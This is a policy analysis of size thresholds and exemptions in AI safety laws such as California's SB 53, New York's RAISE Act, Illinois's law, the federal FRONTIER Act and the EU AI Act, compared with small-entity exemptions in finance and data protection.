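American cash reporting law has both an aggregation rule and an anti-circumvention rule. Under the aggregation rule, banks compare a daily total with the $10,000 limit. An anti-circumvention rule covers conduct arranged to stay just outside another rule. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. The ban applies even if the money is lawful and the owner has paid tax on it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

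Civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to an offense without charging the owner, made the ban harsher. IRS agents looked for repeated deposits just under $10,000 and seized the accounts. In 2013 they took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and said she had kept her deposits small to save the bank paperwork. They had earlier taken about $63,000 from Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer. Prosecutors charged neither of them with a crime.

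The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in 91% of the 278 investigations it sampled. The rule was meant to expose hidden crime, but it had mostly reached people and businesses suspected only of avoiding the report, including restaurants, jewelers and gas stations. Investigators had concentrated on these cases partly because the Justice Department encouraged seizures that they could settle quickly, and drug and money laundering cases took longer.

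The IRS said in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, and Congress made this binding in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The agency may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. Owners can also get a prompt court hearing. The restriction applies only to the IRS, so other agencies can still use the older, broader power.

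The ban on splitting caused these seizures, not the daily total, because it made an ordinary habit, staying under a limit, into evidence of a crime. SB 53's counting clause resembles the daily total. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP has done nothing wrong, whatever its reasons, and it can work out in advance whether it is under the threshold. A general ban on arranging training to stay below the threshold would remove that certainty, and start-ups that plan carefully to avoid compliance costs would look the most suspicious. Training runs near 10^26 FLOP are far rarer than cash deposits and leave detailed records, so mistakes on the same scale are unlikely. But if legislators want such a ban, they could limit it from the start, as Congress limited the cash rule after 33 years, by penalizing a developer only if it also concealed or misreported its compute.

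## Tiers and exemptions by developer size in AI law

A compute threshold depends only on the model, so a start-up and an established laboratory that train identical models have the same duties. Legislators can add a second test based on the company, usually its revenue or AI spending, and reserve the heavier duties for developers that meet both. The second test can only remove companies from the group that the compute threshold selects, whatever level legislators set for it.

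### One revenue line in three states

California's SB 53 sets its size threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Under the text in AGORA, a smaller company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report with seven basic items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. An ordinary model card can serve as the report. The company must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against safety staff who report such a risk.

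A developer above the $500 million threshold must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Its transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments, and it must send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Only these larger developers face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act sets no fine for a smaller developer that hides an incident, although safety staff can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

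The final law requires less of large developers than an earlier version did. When legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

New York's original RAISE Act covered only developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute, according to the New York State Senate text. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley explains. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

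New York's large developers must also share the cost of running the state's AI office. Those that are privately held must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or has done so in the past five years. Venture capital firms may dislike this disclosure more than the fee.

Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and adds a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first that any state has required. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor can see unredacted records and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A company with revenue of $499 million needs no audit, which gives it a reason to stay below the threshold.

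### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines a developer's revenue and spending. Both figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, and the developer must recalculate them at the start of each month. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it.

| Tier | Size test | Duties added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
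| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The audit in the large tier checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A large developer could therefore pass with a weak framework, as long as the framework met the federal minimum. The verifier in the top tier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

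The federal bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, far below the states' $500 million. But the bill's spending test excludes some companies that the states treat as large. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in yearly revenue might train a single model just above 10^26 operations, at the earlier estimate of $160 million. All three states would treat it as a large developer, but the federal bill would do so only if its other AI spending brought the total to $1 billion. Besides frontier models, the bill counts spending on any other AI development, including software that detects fraud or runs a warehouse.

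In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". This fairly describes the upper tiers, but a start-up that trains one model above 10^26 falls into the lowest tier however little it spends.

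### A start-up with $2 billion and few customers

A start-up might have earned $15 million in the past three years but spent $2 billion of its investors' money on training last year. At $160 million per 10^26 FLOP, that $2 billion would pay for a run of about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest publicly known run.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording for a test based on spending alone. The test would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year.

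| Size test | Is the start-up large? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State laws now: revenue above $500 million in a year | No | It earns about $5 million a year |
| New York's original law: over $100 million in total compute costs | Yes | It spent twenty times that |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: over $1 billion in a year | Yes | It spent twice that |
| FRONTIER Act: revenue and spending together | No | It meets the spending test but not the revenue test |

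Under the revenue test, the start-up could train the largest known model without publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. A test of annual spending could miss it too. If it had spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would have spent $667 million a year, too little to meet the sample test. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would still have covered the full $2 billion.

The bill's $50 million revenue condition is hard to defend as protection for small companies. It affects only developers that have already spent $1 billion on AI, all of which can afford an audit. A developer with few customers can still endanger other people, because a thief could steal a model that nobody has bought, or the developer could lose control of one it uses only internally. The sponsors evidently take these dangers seriously, since the bill makes large developers report on internal use.

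The start-up would still face the bill's daily fines of up to $1 million per violation, which apply in every tier. A transparency report published 30 days late could cost it up to $30 million, twice its revenue for the past three years. In the three states, the same company has similar duties but faces no such fine.

Once the start-up begins to sell its model, it would count as large sooner under the federal bill than under the state laws. Under the bill, it would count as large in the month after its 36-month revenue passed $50 million, and would normally have 90 days to publish a framework. The states use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that went from almost nothing to $600 million in one year would not count as large until the following January.

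### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier rules to mainly target companies. They first argue that training compute is a weak measure of risk. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding in 2024, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and a rule based on each model's training compute would not account for their combined capabilities.

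Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have one model that acts skillfully on its own and a weaker one that knows unpublished details about biological weapons. Together, the two could be more dangerous than either is alone.

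They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it product by product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much of American financial regulation applies to the institution. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on how well its developer keeps monitoring it and responding to new attacks.

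Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and developers change their models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and to report major decisions between those dates.

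But a spending test needs its own definitions. The sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building systems that can match typical human reasoning, and a company could argue for years about which salaries and chips that includes. Ball and Ramakrishnan address a different kind of evasion, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. They argue that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. Their argument is convincing about shell companies but doesn't settle which spending counts.

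They call it a sensible intermediate step to combine a model threshold with duties that cover the whole company. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act only partly follow this approach. They require large developers to describe their internal governance and security, but the required framework covers only frontier models, so the weaker model with the biological knowledge could fall outside it. California's whistleblower rules are broader, protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, whatever the training compute.

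California may revisit its size test soon. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend a definition of large developers that applies to "well-resourced" ones. A start-up with $2 billion to spend on training is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department would have good reason to recommend a spending test alongside the revenue threshold.

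### Small firms with dangerous models

Any size test can exempt a small firm that builds a dangerous model. At current estimated prices, a company could train six models of 10^26 FLOP for less than $1 billion and stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, whatever its revenue. Such cases will become more common as training gets cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms built them, a separate set of company-based rules might work. If many people could build them, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use them, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in defenses for critical infrastructure. They argue that the largest developers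 would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk will probably appear at those companies first.

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model applies to frontier developers of any size, which addresses part of the problem. This seems sensible, since small developers avoid the cost of yearly audits but can still have a model suspended if it is about to cause a disaster. However, without audits or published frameworks, officials may learn of the danger late.

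### What investors and safety advocates want

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, argues that even legal duties that apply to every company favor large ones. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, told Lawfare that bigger firms have more resources to handle legal complexity. Axios (2025) reported a16z's view that mandatory disclosures would be "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups.

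The argument is sound where costs are fixed. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 40% at one with $5 million. The argument is weaker against rules with a high compute threshold. The same $2 million is only 0.1% of what the start-up in the example spent on training. The firm's complaint in Axios was also about a much wider range of bills, including some that would require warning labels on AI products.

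The venture capital firm a16z prefers a revenue test for developer size. In a conversation published by the firm, Appenzeller and Perault say that compute and training-cost tests fail to separate start-ups from larger developers. This is a fair criticism of low thresholds, which a well-funded young company can easily cross. The firm also has a financial interest in a revenue test, because venture-backed companies often spend heavily for years before they earn much, and the test exempts them during that time.

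Some safety advocates are more concerned about what the duties require than about which developers have them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. It says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least judge adequacy, but only for very large developers. Moving more companies into the large tier would do little to address ARI's objection, because the rules for that tier mainly hold companies to their own promises.

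### Dollar figures without indexing

None of the three states adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, a company earning $372 million today would reach the threshold in ten years without growing in real terms. New York's AI office, starting in 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency, starting in 2029, must include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly reports, but only legislators can change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act doesn't automatically adjust its figures for inflation either, though the official who may raise them must consider it.

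Inflation affects these tests much less than the industry's rapid growth does. A start-up whose revenue doubles every year would go from $60 million to $500 million in just over three years. For spending tests, improvements in chips also outweigh inflation and have the opposite effect. If the performance of AI chips per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, $1 billion will buy about seven times as much compute in five years, so developers could train much larger models without reaching the large tier. Indexing the spending threshold to inflation would raise it and exempt slightly more developers.

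## How small-entity exemptions fared in finance and data protection

California's size test for AI developers is the only one in force, and it is less than a year old, so there is little record of how well such tests protect small firms. Finance and data protection have much older exemptions. Legislators usually hope that an exemption will last, save small organizations real work, and still leave the rules covering the organizations that account for most of the danger. An exemption in American securities law has lasted and grown. A European privacy exemption gave small firms almost no relief, and a higher limit in banking law left a large bank under lighter rules before it failed.

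### An auditor's check that small companies can skip

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Small companies complained about the cost, and early figures from the Government Accountability Office supported their complaint. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

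The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept postponing the auditor's check for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, told a House committee that small companies needed no further delay, as Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox* reported. But the delays continued, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent.

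The exemption has grown since then. In 2012 Congress extended it to "emerging growth companies", firms that have recently gone public, as the SEC's *Amendments to Smaller Reporting Company Definition* explains. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million. Weaver's *SEC Poised to Expand Audit Attestation Exemption* expected this to exempt more than 500 additional companies. Yet a 2011 SEC study, summarized by JD Supra, had supported keeping the attestation requirement for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million.

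The SEC could widen the exemption on its own because the 2010 law defines the exempt group by the SEC's filing categories. In May 2026 it proposed to require the check only of companies whose float had reached $2 billion for two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The new threshold is nearly 27 times the original $75 million, while consumer prices have less than doubled since 2002. The SEC estimated that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

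The SEC's proposed exemption would no longer protect only small companies. It would cover 80.8% of companies that file on domestic forms but only 6.5% of total public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Auditors would still check the companies that account for the other 93.5%.

The exemption's savings are harder to measure. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined audit fees at 96 companies from 2019 to 2023 and found them 19% higher at nonexempt companies than at exempt ones. The sample was too small and selective to represent all public companies. Nonexempt companies also tend to be larger and would pay more for an audit anyway, so the 19% difference reflects more than the cost of the auditor's check. Exempt companies still have to publish audited accounts and assess their own controls, so they save only part of the cost of compliance.

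Critics of the SEC's proposal argue that the exemption also harms investors. In comments summarized by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, they cite research by Ge, Koester and McVay suggesting that exempt companies take longer to fix weak controls. They also cite GAO on higher rates of restatement, the correction of accounts already published. Small companies have fewer accountants and might make more mistakes with or without an auditor's check, so higher restatement rates alone don't prove that the exemption causes them. The slower repairs are more worrying, because an auditor's check is meant to press managers to fix known problems.

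### How researchers detect firms staying small

If a new duty starts at a size limit, some firms may try to stay just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms bunching. To measure it, a researcher counts the firms in narrow size bands and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the limit. The curve gives an estimate of how many firms would be in each band without the rule. The excess just below the limit is

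b = (N − E) / E

where N is the number of firms observed there and E is the number the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 100 companies with a float between $70 million and $75 million, and 120 have one, the excess is 20%.

Companies could bunch below a threshold for other reasons, such as a preference for round numbers, so researchers also look at years when the rule didn't apply. Dharmapala (2023) collected public float figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. Companies did not detectably bunch below $75 million before Sarbanes-Oxley, but they did afterward, so the law probably caused the change.

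Bunching also gives some idea of what firms think a rule will cost them. A company that gives up growth to avoid a duty presumably expects the duty to cost more than the lost growth. But a company can sometimes get below a limit without giving up growth. Public float, for instance, falls if insiders buy shares from outside investors, even if the business doesn't change.

This method would be of little use for checking how AI developers respond to a compute threshold, because it needs enough firms to fit a reliable curve and too few developers train models near the threshold. If one of them stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would learn more by reading its training plans than by counting models. A developer can also choose the size of a training run more precisely than a bank can control its growth.

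### Banks that grew more slowly

Many American banking rules depend on a bank's size. Governance and auditing rules become stricter at $500 million in assets and again at $1 billion, and banks below $3 billion can qualify for less frequent examinations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, added thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion.

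Banks with more than $10 billion in assets faced a cap on the fees they could charge shops for debit card payments. Those that stayed above the limit for four quarters in a row also had to run and publish yearly stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), plotted the distribution of banks' assets by quarter and found banks bunching under $10 billion. The fee cap gave them a strong reason to stay below the limit, because crossing it reduced their income as well as adding paperwork.

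*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly than banks not near one. Other banks crossed the threshold quickly. Marsh and Jacobs, writing for the Kansas City Fed, found that some banks near a Dodd-Frank threshold grew faster over the long run, mainly by merging with other banks. A bank that expects to pay the cost of crossing may want to become much larger at once to spread that cost over more business. A size threshold meant to help small banks can therefore encourage some of them to merge into larger ones.

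Bunching can also work against the law's purpose. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in poorer neighborhoods, and a 1995 reform gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a simpler evaluation. Researchers summarizing their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) report significant bunching below that limit from 1996 to 2004 and none from 1986 to 1993.

*Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compared changes after the reform at banks that were already near the limit with changes at other banks. Banks near the limit slowed their growth, especially in property and business lending. The simpler evaluation also reduced lending in the low- and moderate-income areas the act was meant to help, because banks near the limit rejected a larger share of loan applications there and other banks did not make up the lost lending.

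Smaller steps in regulation seem to reduce this problem. In 2019 regulators replaced the single group of banks above $50 billion with four groups, each with somewhat stricter rules than the one below it. In *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, Siedlarek and Wang examined banks from 2016 through 2023 and found less bunching below $50 billion after regulators removed that limit. This is good evidence that the limit had caused at least some of the bunching.

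### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion limit

In 2010 Congress set $50 billion in assets as the point where a bank came under stricter federal rules because its failure might endanger others. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the limit. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The Fed used that power sparingly in its 2019 rules.

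The bank's assets then almost tripled in three years, reaching $209 billion at the end of 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured amount, so most of its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Although the bank was below the $250 billion limit, the government feared that its failure would spread to other banks, so it soon guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

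In a review released by Vice Chair Michael Barr in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first. It also criticized supervisors for acting too slowly, and argued that the looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had made their work harder. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. That would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on three months before the failure. The bank's first stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024.

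Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had overseen the 2019 rules and denied that they were to blame for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. There are good arguments for his view. The bank lost money because interest rates rose and its bonds fell in value, but the Fed's main stress scenario in 2022 had interest rates falling, so an earlier test might have missed the problem. Supervisors also knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed.

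The higher limit probably made the failure more likely by removing a liquidity rule the bank would have broken. It is much less clear that the old rules would have saved the bank, since supervisors were slow to act on problems they had already found.

The case also weakens the argument that a regulator can safely exempt firms if it keeps the power to bring dangerous ones back under stricter rules. The Federal Reserve had that power over banks with more than $100 billion in assets but didn't use it to close the gap at Silicon Valley Bank. If Congress gave an AI regulator similar discretion, it could also require the regulator to review any exempt developer that grew unusually fast.

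### A privacy exemption with almost nobody in it

Under Article 30 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must keep a record of how they process personal data, including what data they hold, why they hold it and whom they share it with. Article 30(5) exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees, but only if their processing is occasional, involves no sensitive data and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

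Most small firms fail the first of these conditions. A plumbing company with five employees processes personal data every time it pays them. The law firm Michalsons calls the exemption impractical because most smaller firms regularly use personal data for marketing, staff management and customer service. According to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, the EU's data protection authorities admitted that the exemption "did not always achieve its goal". Its conditions removed most of the relief that the 250-employee limit seemed to offer.

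In May 2025 the European Commission tried to correct both the exemption's size limit and its conditions. An early plan would have extended the exemption to companies with up to 500 employees (Euronews, 2025). The final proposal set the limit at 750 and withheld the exemption only from processing likely to create a high risk, according to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025). The authorities asked why 750 was better than 500, while some member governments wanted 1,000 (Council of the European Union, 2025).

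The governments that wanted a threshold of 1,000 employees prevailed. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), exempts organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is likely to create a high risk. They must also keep records if their core business involves large-scale, regular monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive or criminal data. They need to record only those activities, so a company with one risky project no longer has to document its payroll as well.

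The European Parliament approved the change in late November 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), last updated on 27 November, the Council still had to adopt it formally. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that the texts in the wider package each received between 572 and 627 votes, and that the Commission estimated savings of €380 million a year.

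The new exemption may still save less work than its supporters expect. *GDPR record-keeping simplification* (2025), from the marketing trade body FEDMA, predicted that most companies would still need to keep records under the original proposal. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, wrote that the agreed version changes "barely anything", because companies must still work out which of their activities are high-risk. To do that, they have to know what data they hold and how they use it, and most of that information belongs in the record anyway.

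Roccia expects many exempt companies to keep their records because they find them useful. Customers, banks or insurers could make an exemption worthless by demanding compliance anyway, but there is little evidence that this has happened with GDPR records. AK Europa, which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, opposes the exemption, arguing that companies without records will understand their own data use less well and that authorities will find the law harder to enforce.

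Another weakness, which got less attention, is that the record-keeping exemption tests company size only by whether there are fewer than 1,000 employees. The text as a whole is meant to help "small mid-caps", a new category of company that must meet that employee limit and also have either no more than €200 million in turnover or no more than €172 million in assets. Under the exemption, a company with 900 employees and €5 billion in turnover would qualify for the same relief as a small manufacturer, although it would still need to keep records of risky processing, which limits the damage. An AI developer can also have few employees and enormous resources, so headcount alone would be a poor size test for frontier rules.

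### California's adjustable revenue limit

California's privacy law combines a size test with tests of what a company does with data. It covers a business if its yearly revenue exceeds a set limit, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A 2020 ballot measure raised the consumer threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 and stopped counting devices, according to Jackson Lewis. The law can therefore cover a data broker with the same revenue as a small restaurant that is exempt because it keeps only ordinary customer records.

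California's revenue limit rises with inflation, unlike the GDPR's employee limit. The statute, as quoted by Counsel Stack, requires the state's privacy agency to adjust the limit in January of every odd-numbered year. It rose from $25 million to $26.625 million in January 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024).

This 6.5% increase was smaller than it should have been. The Attorney General had previously been responsible for the adjustments, according to the California Legislature's *CA AB3286*, but the limit was still at its original $25 million when the agency took over in 2024. The law then required the agency to adjust only for the previous two years' change in prices. Californian prices had risen by about a quarter since legislators wrote the limit in 2018, so a full adjustment would have raised it to roughly $31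 million. Every later increase will start from the lower figure unless legislators correct it.

An AI law could easily avoid California's mistake. Legislators could write the starting year and the formula into the statute and have the new figure take effect on a set date, whether or not an official publishes it. Companies could then calculate the correct limit themselves if an adjustment came late.

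### Why some exemptions worked better

The exemptions in finance proved very durable. Regulators and legislators repeatedly widened them, partly because the companies that benefited had a strong incentive to ask for more. None of the main limits came down. For AI rules meant to keep covering dangerous developers, the risk that an exemption will grow is therefore at least as concerning as the risk that it will disappear.

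The GDPR exemption also survived, but few small firms could use it because it required that they process personal data only occasionally, and most small businesses do so regularly. The new condition, which excludes high-risk processing, works better because such processing is less common. An AI law could repeat the original mistake if, for example, it exempted small developers only while they had no outside users.

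Whether a rule still covers the main risk after exempting small entities depends largely on what the size test measures. Public float suits the Sarbanes-Oxley rule because it is the amount that outside investors could lose. A bank's total assets are a weaker guide to how quickly its customers might withdraw their money, and Silicon Valley Bank was under lighter rules even though very few of its deposits were insured. The $500 million revenue test in the state AI laws has a similar weakness, since a developer's sales are a poor guide to what its models can do.

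## Exemptions for open models and scientific research

A revenue threshold does little to protect universities. Many large private ones take in more than $500 million a year, so if one trained a model with over 10^26 operations, California could treat it as a large frontier developer. To protect researchers, or programmers who give their models away, legislators need to exempt specific kinds of people or activities. The EU has several such exemptions, New York has one for universities, and American export law has had them for decades.

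### What the EU exempts

| Exemption in the AI Act | What it requires | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research, Article 2(6) | Scientific research is the sole purpose of developing and using the system or model | The whole act |
| Research before release, Article 2(8) | The system or model is not yet on the market or in service, and nobody is testing it in real-world conditions | The whole act, until release |
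| Open-source systems, Article 2(12) | A free and open-source license; the system is not high-risk, prohibited or subject to the act's transparency rules | The whole act |
| Open-source general-purpose models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | An open license, public weights and no systemic risk | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a representative in the EU |

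The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU legislators changed none of the four when they amended the act in July 2026.

The word "sole" makes the scientific research exemption narrow. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads it to mean that a model must be both trained and deployed only for research. The act doesn't define scientific research, but its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) contrast it with "product-oriented" research. A company that trained a model to study how reasoning develops, then used it to improve a chatbot, would probably lose the exemption.

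The exemption for research before release is broader because it also covers commercial work. It ends when the developer puts the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. They also count using a model internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, so a company can't avoid the act just by keeping its model in-house.

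The exemption does not free a laboratory planning a commercial release from every duty while its model is still in development. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### Publishing a model with a paper

AI researchers routinely post their code and weights online when they publish a paper, and leading conferences encourage it. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that this practice can bring a university under the AI Act. The research exemption covers models that researchers put into service, for example by using them or giving them to a collaborator. The exemption's wording doesn't include putting a model on the market, and posting a model for anyone to download may count as that.

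A university that posts model weights beside a paper has two good arguments that it is exempt from the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Posting the weights is arguably not a commercial activity, and *Recital 109*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from those duties and only encourages them to comply voluntarily. Wernick and Meding answer that EU law defines commercial activity so broadly that even a nonprofit can engage in it, and that recitals aren't binding.

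They also use a dictionary definition of research, "systematic investigation", to suggest that uploading a model isn't research. This is their weakest argument, because other scientists often can't check a result without the model. A court would probably side with a university that posted a model only so that others could study it. But the university would have to risk losing, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

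It is harder to tell whether the research exemption covers projects that mix academic and commercial work. A university may start a project with a company as pure science, and the company may later want to sell the result. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers often can't foresee when a project will become commercial. Some legal commentators accept that a corporate research unit such as Google Health can do scientific research in the act's sense, so the exemption doesn't depend only on who employs the researchers. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, so a university in that role could be responsible for a model it built with several companies.

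Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish models, perhaps with a label marking them as not yet compliant. They also want safeguards to stop companies from releasing commercial products this way. Until then, they advise researchers to state that a model is only for research and to make anyone who downloads it agree to that, although they admit this works poorly for general-purpose models.

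That advice conflicts with the open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines, published a month later, deny that exemption to any model whose license limits it to research or non-commercial use. A cautious university that restricts its model to research therefore strengthens its claim to the research exemption but loses the open-source one. The EU could fix this by letting nonprofit research bodies rely on either exemption without restricting who may use their models.

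### What counts as open

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The license may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public. But it can't require companies with many users to get a separate license, as Meta's Llama licenses have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

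The developer also can't make money from access. A start-up doesn't qualify if it gives its model to academics but charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the developer needs the data purely for security. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version. These conditions keep large companies from claiming the exemption for models that are open in name only, but they also rule out some common ways for small developers to make money.

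Even a fully open developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because releasing weights reveals little about what went into them. The exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53* also excludes models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model above 10^25 FLOP generally has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

### The American texts

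New York's university exemption survived the 2026 amendments. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research, so a university that sold access to a model would be exempt for its research but not for its sales. The act is less clear about research that a company pays for. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York institutions that share a computing center, and this exemption isn't limited to research.

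The exemption depends on an institution's location and type. A Massachusetts university whose model operated in New York would not qualify, and neither would an independent nonprofit laboratory, even if its work were purely academic.

California's law has no such exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A university's main protection in California, as in Illinois, is the 10^26 threshold.

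The federal FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer makes no exception for universities. But under the U.S. House text, sharing a model with someone mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a laboratory could give a university team early access for safety testing without deploying the model. This exemption is useful because a developer that had to publish a report before every outside test might allow fewer tests. The exemption wouldn't cover posting the weights for everyone, because most people who download a model want to use it.

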